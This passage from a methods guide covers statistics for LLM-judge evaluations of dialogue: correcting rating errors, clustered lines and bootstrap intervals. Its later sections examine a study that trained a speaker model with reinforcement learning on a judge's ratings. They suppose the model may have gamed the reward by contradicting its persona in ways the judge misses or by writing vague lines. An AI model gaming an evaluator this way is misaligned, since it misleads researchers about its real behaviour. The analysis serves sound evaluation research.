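- how the researcher chose lines for human labelling, and how many came from each condition
- a confidence interval for the corrected result, and which sources of uncertainty it covers.

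Correcting for rating errors can reveal that a comparison is inconclusive. Crayton corrected one comparison using 48 labelled replies per prompt. The estimate fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so the corrected figure couldn't establish whether there was an effect.

#### Labels that miss the construct

All of these methods correct the judge towards the human labels, so they can't help if those labels measure the wrong thing. Suppose 30% of the lines are sceptical and another 10% only grumble about the cost. If the coders forget that the codebook excludes grumbling and count those lines as sceptical, a perfect correction gives 40%. Collecting more labels from the same coders would narrow the interval around 40%, not move it towards 30%.

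This risk exists in practice. Desai and colleagues found six measurement tasks for which researchers hadn't reported how well coders agreed on the reference labels. For some other tasks, researchers had reported only low or moderate agreement.

### Lines from the same conversation

The margins above are calculated as if every line were independent evidence, but lines from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. If the chair of one meeting is hostile to the closure, everyone at that meeting may sound more sceptical. The intraclass correlation, $\rho_c$, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if lines from the same conversation are no more alike than lines from different ones, and 1 if all the lines within each conversation get the same label.

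For conversations of $k$ lines each, the number of independent lines that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho_c}$$

With 100 conversations of 10 lines each and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000/3.7, or about 270 lines. A 95% confidence interval that ignores the correlation between lines in the same conversation would be only about half as wide as it should be. For a rate of 30%, it would be ±2.8 points instead of ±5.5.

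Making the conversations longer adds little information. With 100 lines in each of the 100 conversations, the researcher would have 10,000 lines, but only as much information as about 326 independent lines would give. Using 200 conversations of 10 lines each would give as much as about 540. For the same reason, it is better to have people label a few lines from many conversations than many lines from a few.

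A bootstrap can produce a confidence interval that accounts for similarity between utterances from the same conversation. The researcher repeatedly draws whole conversations at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the corrected rate each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this approach for 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had labelled as similar or not. It resampled the 82 papers instead of the individual pairs, and also redrew GPT-5.4's error rates each time, so the interval covered uncertainty from both the choice of papers and the error rates. If a dialogue study reuses the same few personas in many conversations, it should resample the personas, because conversations with the same persona may also be alike.

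### Training a model on the judge's ratings

Unlike the speakers discussed so far, a speaker trained by reinforcement learning on the judge's ratings can gain reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Abdulhai and colleagues used the prompt-to-line metric as a training reward, with a small Llama model as the speaker and a larger one as the judge.

They first trained the model to imitate existing dialogues, without using the ratings as a reward, and then added reinforcement learning. The same judge also supplied these scores:

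| Role | Before training | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Therapy patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The gains are relative to the starting score. In open conversation, for example, 58.5% means a rise of 36.2 points.

Most of that rise came from imitation, which reached 0.980 without reinforcement learning. The imitated dialogues came from Llama and two other models that had already scored higher. Abdulhai and colleagues thought Llama's dialogue was more varied than that of the highest-scoring model, so the score may have risen partly because the trained model's dialogue became less varied. For patients, imitation lowered the score, so the whole improvement came from reinforcement learning.

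#### Why the judge's old error rates don't apply

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's errors can depend on the output it rates, so researchers generally can't apply error rates measured on one agent to another. After training, a model is in effect a new agent, and the training has selected for whatever output the judge passes.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of consistent lines and 5% of inconsistent ones. Even a perfectly consistent speaker would score only 0.80. If training raises the score to 0.98, the error rates must have changed, but the score alone doesn't show why. The model may now write plainer lines that the judge rates correctly, which would be harmless. It may instead have learned to mention its persona's favourite topics while contradicting the persona in ways the judge misses. It may also avoid specifics, since a metric based on contradictions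 can give vague lines high scores.

#### The human check

Abdulhai and colleagues say that human ratings support the improvement. Their main text describes a check of ten dialogues, while the appendix describes 30 survey questions about the trained models, ten for each role. The survey also had 45 questions about untrained models, but the tables of agreement between people and the judge don't separate the two groups, so they can't show whether the judge was still accurate on the trained models.

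Ten questions per role is also very few. Even if people had rated all ten of the patient's lines as consistent, the 95% interval would extend down to about 0.69, not far above the score of 0.657 before training.

The trained model did about as well as the original on a general test of following instructions, so training doesn't seem to have damaged it broadly. When GPT-4o-mini rated the quality of the trained models' conversations, the patients scored poorly on adaptivity (40%) and informativeness (35%). Without matching scores from before training, it's unclear whether training made the patients worse.

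#### What an independent test would need

The most direct test is to have people rate a mix of lines from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the patient's scores of 0.657 and 0.904 were accurate, 200 independent lines from each version would be enough to estimate the gain to within about 8 percentage points. Lines from the same persona aren't independent, so the test would need more than 200 from each version.

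The test should use new personas and conversation partners. Abdulhai and colleagues generated 40 new conversations after training, but with ten existing personas, so a model could do well by learning to play those characters. People should also record whether each line expresses the persona, contradicts it or is neutral, which would reveal a model that had learned to avoid contradictions by writing neutral lines.

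A judge model from another company, given a differently worded prompt, could rate many more lines than people could. It shouldn't be used in training or in choosing the final model, and people would still have to check its errors separately on lines from before and after training. A program that uses only surface features could show whether the gain comes from something as simple as shorter lines.

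Abdulhai and colleagues hope to use the simulated patients to train AI counsellors, so they ultimately want the patients to be realistic, and none of this would show that they are. To test that, researchers could train one counsellor with the original patients and another with the improved ones, and compare how well each does with real people.
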